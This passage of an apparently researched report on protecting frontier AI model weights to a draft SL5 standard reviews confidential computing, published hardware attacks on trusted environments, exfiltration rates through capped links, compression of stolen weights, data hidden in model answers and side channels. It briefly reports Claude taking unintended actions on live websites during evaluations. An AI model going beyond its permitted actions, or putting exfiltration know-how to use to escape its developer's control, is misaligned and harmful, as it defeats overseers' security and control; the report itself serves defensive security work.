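| The accelerator controls its own isolation | No, it relies on a protected virtual machine on the host | No, as with Hopper | No, the host processor is still part of what the owner must trust |
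| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not in the eight-accelerator mode | Yes, for up to eight in one virtual machine | Yes, across the rack |
| Only signed code runs | Yes for firmware; other code depends on the host's protected environment | As with Hopper | Attestation also covers the running workload |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | "Sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope | As with Hopper | Not among the protections Nvidia lists |

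Rubin's biggest improvement is in the links. A frontier model needs many accelerators, so Hopper's unencrypted links left a large gap in protection against wiretaps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that protects the weights on the processor, in the accelerator's memory and on every link between them.

Rubin also brings confidential computing to Nvidia's own host processors. Many Blackwell accelerators sit in racks with Nvidia's Grace processor instead of an Intel or AMD one, and Nvidia's comparison of its processors lists no confidential computing for Grace. Those racks therefore appear to lack the host half of the protected path. Nvidia says its Blackwell racks underpin many of today's largest AI deployments. Grace's successor, Vera, supports confidential computing. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin racks are now in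 full production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

Rubin racks can also do attestation without an internet connection, which the air-gapped network in the SL5 draft would require. However, the cluster cannot detect a revoked certificate until someone physically brings in updated revocation data.

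Rubin's accelerator still depends on the host processor. Nvidia presents the single trust domain as a strength, and it is convenient for a customer who wants to rent a rack and keep the cloud provider out. For an SL5 defender, however, a flaw in the processor's protected environment still exposes the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the owner must also trust the network cards, the switches and their firmware, and that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make this hardware.

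#### Who promises what about physical attacks

Nvidia's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, so Thiergart and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, and they name interposers on the link between processor and accelerator and on the host's main memory. An interposer is a device that an attacker inserts into a connection to observe or alter its traffic.

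Nvidia can keep the first promise with its own encryption. The second depends on Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt the host's memory, but both companies treat interposers on that memory as out of scope. A customer who reads only Nvidia's document could therefore believe that the host's memory is protected against interposers, when no one has undertaken to provide that protection.

Gu and colleagues say that opening the accelerator's package to reach the memory inside is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is a reasonable argument about criminals, but an SL5 attacker can afford to ruin many chips while practising.

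#### Google and Amazon

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips could in principle come closer to the draft's requirements. Each company designs the accelerator and much of the server around it, and runs the cloud that rents it out, so it could build isolation that does not depend on Intel or AMD. But the same company would then make the chip, operate the host and sign the report that the chip is safe. A developer that wants protection from its cloud provider gains little from such isolation unless an outsider can check the design.

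There is much less public evidence about either chip's isolation than about Nvidia's, and too little to say whether either meets the SL5 demands. An AI company that trains on them should ask for an examination like the one Gu and colleagues made of the H100.

### Harmless operations in a harmful order

Even an accelerator that runs only signed code could leak the weights. Running a model takes a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a result back to the host. Each is legitimate, so a developer would sign them all. If a compromised host can choose their order and the memory they work on, it may be able to combine them so that the results include pieces of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it, and they suggest two.

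#### Checking the sequence

In the first approach, the accelerator checks the whole sequence of operations before it decrypts anything. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) is a research version built at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich by modifying the firmware and drivers of a Huawei Ascend 910A. It treats the entire host as hostile and needs no protected environment on the host processor.

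The model's owner encrypts the weights and the program for each operation, and computes a code that depends on the programs and their order. The host copies the encrypted files to the accelerator and queues the tasks. When the host tells the accelerator to start, the accelerator removes the host's access to its memory. It then recomputes the code and aborts if anyone has added, removed or rearranged a task. It decrypts the weights only after this check passes, and encrypts the results before the host can access them.

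Dhar and colleagues generally found less than 0.1 percent extra running time on models of a realistic size, versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A much smaller model with 125 million parameters ran 0.91 percent slower on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and 16 percent slower on inputs of 50, because the fixed time that encryption adds is a larger share of a short job. That model, which normally loads in a quarter of a second, took 50 to 71 percent longer to load, but the Llama models' loading time did not measurably increase.

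These numbers come from running trained models on a single accelerator, one request at a time. Dhar and colleagues did not measure training, and they excluded side channels. Their design also doesn't encrypt traffic between accelerators, and its encryption method would be too slow to do so. The encryption runs on the chip's small general-purpose cores, which reached at most 6.1 gigabytes a second. A Blackwell accelerator's links to other accelerators carry up to 1,800 gigabytes a second, about 300 times as much, so encrypting them takes dedicated hardware. *Ascend-CC* is good evidence that an accelerator can do without a trusted host, but it does not show how much overhead this would add in a training cluster.

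The design doesn't solve the physical problem either. Dhar and colleagues argue that a cloud provider with physical access can't defeat it, since everything that enters or leaves the chip is encrypted. But the weights are decrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, so the argument holds for an attacker who taps the connector but not for one who can get inside the package.

#### Verified fused kernels

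The second proposal is to run only fused kernels that someone has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel does the work of many small ones in a single step, so the host has far fewer kernels to rearrange. A developer could start on this without waiting for a chip maker, though Thiergart and colleagues expect it to complicate the developer's own engineering.

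Verifying the kernels may be hard because a model's answers depend on its weights. Every useful kernel therefore reveals something about the weights, and verification requires a limit on how much it may reveal. No one has yet published measurements of this approach's overhead on a frontier model.

Both proposals suit a finished model that answers users, because its sequence of operations rarely changes. They suit research much less well, because someone studying a model's inner workings may want a new sequence every few minutes, including ones that read weights out on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method is workable for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

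### What laboratory attacks have broken

In 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail targeted the encrypted memory of host processors. All three use an interposer between a memory module and its socket, so the attacker has to open the server. They exploit the deterministic encryption that server processors use for memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret key from enough repetitions.

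*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains why the vendors accepted this weakness. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version gave up that variation and can protect up to a terabyte.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it broke | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Intel's protected environment for individual programs, SGX | Out of scope |
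| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server, and an interposer costing about $50 | Encrypted memory on Intel and AMD servers | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory, control of its operating system, and under $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys on fully updated Intel machines, and secret keys inside an AMD protected virtual machine | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
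| GPUHammer (2025) | Permission to run code on the same GPU; no physical access | Accuracy of models in the GPU's memory | Turn on error correction |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (2026) | Software only | The secret from which the processor's attestation keys derive | None that bears on this flaw in particular |

TEE.fail matters most because, unlike the two earlier attacks, it works on the processors that new clusters use, a difference SecurityWeek also stresses. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier research had put the price of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Other attacks that vendors now dismiss as too expensive could also become cheaper.

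Their most important result for AI concerns attestation. With a stolen Intel key, they could sign a report falsely stating that an unprotected machine was protected. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and they passed Nvidia's check this way while running GPU workloads with no protection. Without breaking the accelerator itself, they removed the reason to trust the host's reports about it.

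A weakness in the host's protected environment can also expose a model more directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by watching ciphertext. This account is secondhand, but it suggests that weights can leak even when an attacker sees them only in encrypted form.

#### The vendors' replies

AMD confirmed the result in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it plans no mitigation because its threat model does not cover physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic. One reason it gives is that Intel has already discontinued the older design that resisted such attacks, partly for performance reasons.

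The vendors have a fair point, because they sell these processors for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep strangers away from the machines. Many of the products that TEE.fail defeated were blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine at home, where that expectation is least likely to hold. An AI company with its own guarded data hall is much closer to what Intel and AMD assumed.

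#### Attacks that need no screwdriver

Researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to flip individual bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. One flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to under 1 percent. The attack damages a model but does not copy it. The researchers did not demonstrate it on the high-bandwidth memory in chips like the H100. The attacker must also be able to run code on the same GPU, which the SL5 draft's rule on signed code would make difficult. Error correction blocks the single-bit flips the researchers found, with a small loss of speed and memory, so the attack is a modest sabotage risk for a training cluster.

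*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which researchers ran their own code on the security processor of an AMD EPYC Milan chip and extracted its root attestation secret. Anyone who has that secret can presumably derive attestation keys for any firmware version, and so make a vulnerable machine appear up to date. The attack is evidence that attestation can fail without anyone opening the server. Milan is an old generation that went on sale in 2021, however, and the result does not automatically apply to newer chips.

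#### What this means for a guarded cluster

TEE.fail does not prove that a technician could steal the weights from a guarded hall. The attacker would have to control a server's operating system and also either install an interposer in the running cluster or take the server out and bring it back. Guards, escorts and cameras make each of these harder. In the experiments on Nvidia's system, the researchers did not read anything from a protected accelerator's memory.

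Guarding the cluster may not be enough, because a key stolen from one genuine processor can sign false reports about another. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it against a distant cluster. This works if the attacker can reach the developer's key server over a network and that server accepts reports from any genuine processor. The air gap in the SL5 draft removes the network access. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the specific processors known to be in secure places and refusing keys to all others. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* describe related schemes in which a known data centre or organisation vouches for the machine.

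With such a list of approved processors, confidential computing is useful to a developer that keeps its machines in its own building. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account would also have to defeat the protected environment, probably without touching the hardware. The protection is weaker when somebody else holds the machine, as when weights are installed on a customer's premises or in a rented hall whose staff the developer did not vet. The operator then has plenty of time to carry out the 2025 attacks, and the list doesn't help if the operator's machines are on it. I would not count confidential computing as protection against a state in that setting until the processors have a different kind of memory encryption.

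### The test that would settle it

An AI company or a government institute could resolve most of this by giving independent attackers a production Vera Rubin rack, set up as Nvidia recommends and running a large model whose weights no outsider has seen. The attackers would win by producing a substantial part of the weights or by getting the key server to release the key to an unprotected machine. They would get three attempts, each with more access than the last.

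- In the first, they would control the host's operating system, the network and the management controllers, but could not touch the hardware.
- In the second, they could also handle the boards, cables and memory modules.
- In the third, they could open the accelerator's package.

The organisers would publish the time and money each attempt took, including the failed ones. They would also repeat the first attempt during a training run and during interpretability research, because a model is easiest to defend against composition attacks when it is answering users.

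If the attackers won the first round, developers would have to defend the host as if it could read the weights, and the independent accelerator in the SL5 draft would become urgent. If they lost the first round but won the second cheaply, as the 2025 results suggest they might, confidential computing would still be worth buying for a guarded data hall, but it would be a poor reason to send weights anywhere else. Chip designers could use the cost of the third round to judge how much tamper protection they need.

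A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because a state may have better attackers than the organisers can hire. The organisers could narrow that gap by giving their attackers Nvidia's firmware source code, which a state running a top-priority operation could probably steal.

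## Network security: whether weights can be kept in while research goes on

An attacker who gets past the accelerator's protection still has to move the weights, a very large file, out of the building. The Security Level 5 Task Force wants to prevent this by isolating the protected network from the outside and severely limiting how fast data can leave through its innermost exits. The alternative is to keep research networks connected and rely on monitoring and least privilege (giving each person and program only the access their work requires).

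The disagreement is mainly about how much isolation interferes with work. Isolation is more practical than one might expect if only the company's own researchers use the model and every system that handles the weights is in one building. It works poorly for training across several sites and for public services that generate images or speech.

### The SL5 network from the outside in

The outermost layer is an air gap, meaning no network connection leads outside. The protected network is for developing, training and internally using models, and Thiergart and colleagues allow nothing on it that the public can reach. The network can still cover several data centres and an office in San Francisco if each site meets the SL5 rules and the links between sites are encrypted.

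The weight enclaves sit inside this network. Any system that needs direct access to the weights belongs in one, whether it trains the model, runs it, fine-tunes it or studies its inner workings. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. The draft allows only tested and signed code in the enclaves and bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. Researchers who study a model's inner workings may find that ban harder to work under than the air gap.

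Experiments are less restricted in the wider SL5 network, where code can run before it has passed full human review. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind experiments that AI models write and carry out themselves. The model stays in the enclave and sends out its code, which runs on a confined machine with few privileges.

The last layer is a hardware cap on how many bits per second can leave an enclave. Unlike a monitoring system, the cap works even if an attack goes undetected. An intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still cannot send data out faster than the cap allows. The draft says each company should set the rate according to the size of its models. The cap does not stop harmful data from coming in, so incoming data needs screening.

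### What a slow link buys

Copying a 1-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) out of the cluster would take 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

The same slow link can carry a lot of text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) count about 17 bits per token, an upper bound that treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. At that size, one megabit per second carries roughly 59,000 tokens a second, or 5 billion a day, enough for nearly 1,200 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second without a break.

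A company that had automated its research might want many more copies than that. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the data leaving the enclave. The enclave could delete the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. It could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside work out the details. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move into the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count toward the cap.

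The 93 days are neither a minimum nor a maximum. A thief who could use only a tenth of the link without attracting attention would need about two and a half years. But several things make the theft faster:

| What the thief takes | Data to move | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| The same model, a different tenth from each of ten enclaves | 100 gigabytes per enclave | 9 days |
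| A 100-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 100 gigabytes | 9 days |
| The trillion-parameter model, compressed to 1.15 bits | 144 gigabytes | 13 days |
| The same model, compressed to 0.1 bits | 12.5 gigabytes | 28 hours |

The second row means that a company has to count the combined outflow from all enclaves that hold copies of the same model. If ten enclaves each had a separate limit, an attacker could slowly take a different part of the weights out through each one.

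The two compressed rows come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models to run them cheaply, which limits how far they can compress them. A thief can go further by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink weights stored at 16 bits by 16 to 100 times. If the company already stores its model at 8 bits, the possible reduction is half as large, at 8 to 50 times.

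Brown and colleagues have much better evidence for moderate compression than for compression to 0.1 bits per parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then repaired with further training, scored 54.9 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 56.5 percent before. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. They based the 0.1-bit figure on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not test whether that model could still answer questions. But larger models seemed easier to compress, so a frontier developer can't assume that its own model would be hard to compress.

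*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) finds substantial redundancy in current models' weights, so a program can compress them and later restore them exactly.

A cautious company would therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. If a thief could compress the model to 1.15 bits per parameter, the company would have to lower the cap to about 144 kilobits per second to make the theft take 93 days again. That leaves room for about 8,500 tokens a second.

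#### Compressing the answers too

The defender can use compression as well. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, can run on both sides of the boundary, with both copies predicting each next token. The enclave then sends only what the outside copy needs to correct its predictions. A token that the weak model rates as likely takes almost no data to send, while an unlikely one takes several bits.

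Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations, using small add-ons to adapt the weak model to each topic. The text shrank to about a tenth of its original size, and the receiver could restore it exactly. At that compression ratio, the tighter cap of 144 kilobits would allow about 85,000 tokens a second, more than the original cap allowed without compression, so the defender's compression roughly offsets the thief's.

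Both copies of the weak model must make identical predictions, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. A small mismatch can garble the rest of the message.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far stricter limit, in which the strong model sends only ten bits, each a yes-or-no answer to a weaker model's question. Depending on the test, the weaker model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems it had failed but a stronger model could solve. Much of this came from the weaker model checking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 23 percent with the strong model's answers and 19 percent when the weaker model answered its own questions. The strong model could also see the correct solution while answering, which would not be possible in real use. Ten bits may be enough to point out a mistake, but there is little evidence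 yet that they can replace access to a frontier model.

### When customers are on the other side

The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where this is false. A popular public service can easily break this assumption. Brown and colleagues suppose that 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 3 terabytes in total. At that rate, the legitimate output exceeds the size of a 1-terabyte model in eight hours. If the output were compressed as much as Rinberg and colleagues achieved, this would take about a week.

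*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a company's best model. It argues that the model's total output over its lifetime will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, because a company that expected much heavier use would have found it worthwhile to spend more on training a better model. In addition, most of the tokens a model handles are ones it reads, which don't have to leave.

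The author, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that output limits would cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. The main uncertainty was the ratio of output to weights, and the AI companies have the data on it.

Once the output exceeds the weights, the cap alone can't rule out theft, but the attacker still has to hide the stolen data inside answers that real accounts receive. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this takes by dividing the compressed size of the model by three numbers multiplied together: the data each account receives per day, the number of accounts the attacker controls, and the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 3.6 terabytes, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. The results depend enormously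 on what the service sends:

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the company has a 0.1 percent chance per day of noticing the theft. On that assumption, the text-only theft would succeed 83 percent of the time with compression and less than 1 percent of the time without it. The detection rate is a guess, and it doesn't rise when the attacker is more active, though an attacker who took four days would presumably be much more conspicuous than one who took six months.

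The table suggests that a company can put the systems that generate images and speech outside the boundary and have the language model send them text. The language model's weights then stay behind a text-only link, even when customers receive images or speech.

Very small leaks also add up on a popular service. A commenter discussing *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong supposed that each user session leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model. Stealing the whole model would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or 5.5 months at a billion sessions a month.

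A company can also try to limit how much hidden data each answer can carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely it is that the claimed model honestly produced each token. Answers that fit the model closely can carry little hidden data, and the method puts a numerical bound on the amount. Used with a cap on total outflow, this check limits how much of the permitted outflow a thief can use.

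If the weights get out anyway, a hidden mark in them could help the company learn where the theft happened. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second to embed a mark recording the time and location of the copy, and the mark survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief looking for the mark could remove it.

### Training in more than one place

Isolation is most expensive for a company that trains one model across several sites. Companies do this because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in nearly real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

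An enclave whose link to the outside is limited to 1 megabit per second can't share an ordinary training run with machines elsewhere. In ordinary training, the machines exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change, at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of gradients at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes. Sending that at 1 megabit per second would take about 185 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Reducing each gradient to a single bit would still leave about 12 days per exchange.

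This is why the draft falls back on encrypted physical media for large transfers. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in six hours moves data at about 740 megabits per second, but accelerators that need new gradients every few seconds would spend nearly all their time waiting for deliveries.

Low-communication training might make the wait tolerable. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps and then merge their changes. Eight groups that merged every 500 steps did as well as machines that exchanged gradients at every step, although the models had at most 400 million parameters. If a step took 30 seconds, 500 steps would last about four hours, which may be long enough for a courier to carry the changes between neighbouring sites.

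Such methods reduce the number of deliveries, but each merge still involves a full set of changes, so the capped link remains unusable. They therefore help only if the company accepts physical media. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model trained with one exchange a day would be as good as one trained normally.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, might suit daily deliveries. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which each site can do alone. A site could also send the text of its attempts over the capped link, at up to 5 billion tokens a day. The draft still treats multi-site training as an open problem and says its rules may make it infeasible.

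A developer that expects to need SL5 therefore has a reason to build one very large site instead of several medium ones. That choice depends on land and power contracts, so the developer has to make it years before switching on the cap.

### Two encryptors in a row

The ban on direct links between enclaves exists because Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that any long-distance line is safe from a state attacker, even with several encryptors on it. If a company could fully trust an encrypted line, weights sent over a fast connection between enclaves could only reach another guarded room.

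They do allow such lines between sites in the wider SL5 network. At each end, the traffic passes through two inline network encryptors, which are boxes that encrypt everything on the line. The two boxes must come from different manufacturers, following a US National Security Agency (NSA) practice called the Rule of Two. The first box encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result, so an eavesdropper who knows a flaw in one product must still get past the other's encryption.

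The benefit depends on the two products failing independently. If they do, a state with a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each one would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking both. But two manufacturers may use the same chip or encryption software. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so a buyer would have to check for shared parts separately.

Using two encryptors at each end also makes outages more likely. A secure encryptor should block traffic when it fails rather than let it through unencrypted, so a fault in any of the four cuts the connection. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the line would be down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such outages among their open questions.

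It is also unclear whether a private company can buy good enough encryption equipment. The draft requires at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption devices that commercial products can meet. The NSA certifies a higher class, called Type 1, but only government bodies and their contractors can get it. Thiergart and colleagues prefer Type 1 where the government cooperates, and do not know whether Level 3 is sufficient against the attacker they consider. Published tests are unlikely to settle this, because people who know which commercial products a state can break have good reason to keep it secret. The most practical course is probably to apply for Type 1 early and keep the weights off long-distance lines in the meantime.

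### Why inspecting the traffic is hard

A connected network needs some way to detect theft in progress. In an ordinary company, firewalls and inspection systems at the edge of the network examine what goes in and out. Most of a training cluster's traffic never reaches the edge because the accelerators send it to each other, in sudden bursts. Guo and Tomlinson describe networks designed to connect tens of thousands of accelerators with as little delay as possible.

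Accelerator links are far too fast for normal inspection equipment. Those of a single Blackwell accelerator can carry as much data as 144 connections of 100 gigabits per second each. Inspection equipment that slowed this traffic even slightly would leave expensive chips idle.

Encryption makes the problem worse because it would hide traffic from the company's own inspection system as well as from wiretappers. The machine-security requirements include encrypted links between accelerators. The company could still see which machines were communicating over those links and how much data they sent, but it couldn't read the data without weakening the encryption.

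Inspecting traffic works better at the boundary of a service that answers users. Brown and colleagues point out that such servers do one narrow job, so unusual kinds of traffic should stand out. But demand varies widely, so an attacker could hide within the normal swings. A cap on outbound data also helps because it forces a thief either to take a long time or to push against an obvious limit.

### The case for zero trust

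Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network. Every user, device and program must prove, and keep proving, its identity and its right to each resource, wherever it is on the network.

Zero trust addresses a weakness of air gaps. A large SL5 network would contain many employees and AI agents, and malware can cross an air gap on a USB device, as Stuxnet did. If the machines inside trusted each other, one malicious employee or infected laptop could do great damage. Under zero trust, the laptop would still not be authorized to open the weights. A company can also introduce zero trust gradually, without moving buildings or taking researchers off the internet.

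Guo and Tomlinson go too far when they write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised, because the protection depends on which component it is. The server that runs the model needs the weights to do its job, so an attacker who controls it already has valid permission to read them. Zero-trust checks can stop the attacker from spreading to other machines, but they do not stop the server from hiding weights in its answers. The company also needs to limit what leaves the server to prevent that.

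Zero trust and isolation therefore work well together, and Guo and Tomlinson themselves mention rate-limited gateways and physical air gaps for some sites. If a company can afford only one at first, zero trust protects more of its everyday work, including research secrets small enough to be sent out without exceeding any cap. A cap protects the weights of a very large model more firmly.

### What Anthropic has tried

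Anthropic put a version of the cap into use in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the company's weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker who had already compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It also described the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it might eventually need.

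The benefit it reported was a side effect of setting a limit, which required its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why. This improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company could get that benefit even if its first limit was far too high to stop a theft.

Anthropic did not publish the rate limit, the size of the models it protected, or any test in which someone tried to get past it. The company was also still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. The announcement is good evidence that a leading company can run such limits alongside a commercial service, but it provides little evidence of how much protection they gave.

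Some of Anthropic's research still relied on live internet access in 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published that October, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. The incidents were not thefts of weights. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tests that depend on live websites could not run on an SL5 network, so researchers there would need copies of the sites, or would have to run the tests elsewhere with less sensitive models.

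Anthropic could also use the suspension to measure how disconnection affects research. It could publish which evaluations it delayed, which worked with offline copies, and which it had to abandon. It could also provide the figure Redwood Research wanted by measuring how much data leaves its weight-holding servers in a month and comparing that with the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. If the output were a small fraction of that size and most evaluations worked offline, the objection to isolating internal research would be much weaker. If the output were many times larger, the company would have to withhold its strongest model from the public or accept that no cap on outgoing data can guarantee the model's safety.

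## Physical security: whether AI data centres need intelligence-grade buildings

A cap on network traffic limits only the data sent over cables that the company knows about. An intruder can carry a drive out of the building, and computers leak signals through the air, the power lines and the cooling pipes. Good commercial data centres already have fences, guards and interlocking doors. The dispute is whether adding to these is enough, or whether an AI developer has to build the kind of sealed and shielded rooms in which US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive information.

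There is a strong case for using such rooms for the machines that hold encryption keys and the offices where staff discuss research secrets. The case for fully shielding every rack is weaker, because a slow leak would take years to expose weights of that size. Neither measure does much against an attacker who only wants to stop the cluster and can do so from outside by damaging its power or water supply.

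### What ICD 705 requires

Thiergart and colleagues adapt parts of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for classified intelligence, for SL5. Every system with a network path to the weights must be in a Red Zone, where the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, even where ducts, pipes or cables pass through. The walls must also muffle speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, which can be in the same building.

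Sensors cover every entrance to a Red Zone and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in government-approved containers. Operators cannot lock a running accelerator in such a container, so a data hall would presumably need the five-minute response. On a large campus, that would mean stationing guards close to the hall.

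The SL5 draft requires cables that carry weight-enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. It requires this even for encrypted traffic, whereas the intelligence agencies require it only for unencrypted traffic.

The rules also cover offices. A researcher in San Francisco can log in to the protected network only from a Red Zone, with no phone or other wireless device in the room.

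The parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on the threat. A company that worries mainly about theft of weights and keys may need fewer than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of research secrets. Soundproofing, for example, protects research secrets but does little to protect the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. At NIST's July 2026 workshop, Luis Cosio of the Task Force presented AI705, a proposed set of additions covering secure work areas and unintended emissions.

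A good commercial site probably falls furthest short of intelligence-grade security in its control of emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards rarely include sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings.

### What a running machine gives away

Computers give off faint radio waves as they work, and their power use changes with what they are doing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards against eavesdropping on such signals. An attacker can listen to a machine that is working normally or plant software designed to make it transmit data this way.

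#### Listening

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on electromagnetic eavesdropping. The researchers held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, while it ran a tiny neural network. From the chip's electromagnetic signals, they recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer. Recovering a typical weight took on the order of 100,000 recordings, and the researchers chose the network's inputs to make recovery easier.

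They then tested an RTX 4090, a gaming card, running a language model with a billion parameters. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres to a metre away, with a pane of glass in between at the longer distance. Changing one weight made a detectable difference across 300,000 recordings.

An antenna that does not touch the machine can therefore pick up information about the weights, but recovering the weights themselves is much harder. The researchers calculate that an attacker might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. They consider this feasible for someone who wants only the small add-on that customises a public model. A proprietary model with a trillion parameters has about 3.5 billion times as many weights as the layer they recovered, and it runs on many accelerators that all emit signals at once.

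Learning a model's general architecture is easier. *Energon* (2025) used power readings from an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, to distinguish language-model architectures of different sizes and layouts. A competitor might find this information useful but would still have to train its own model.

The lack of a publicly reported attack on a frontier cluster is only mildly reassuring. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, concludes that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of eavesdropping. Chip makers keep their designs secret, so independent researchers have trouble checking this.

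#### Transmitting

An attacker who has already planted software or a device in the cluster can send data out much faster. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from an AI safety organisation, collects the rates that researchers have achieved. At those rates, a 1-terabyte model would take from five days to several thousand years to send:

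| Route | Rate achieved | Time for 1 terabyte | Needs special hardware in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips, at close range | 300 kilobits per second | 10 months | No |
| The same, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | No |
| Power line, by varying the processor's workload | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | No |
| Magnetic field, 1.5 m away through a metal cage | 40 bits per second | 6,300 years | No |
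| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180 kilobits per second | 17 months | Yes |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits per second | 5 days | Yes |

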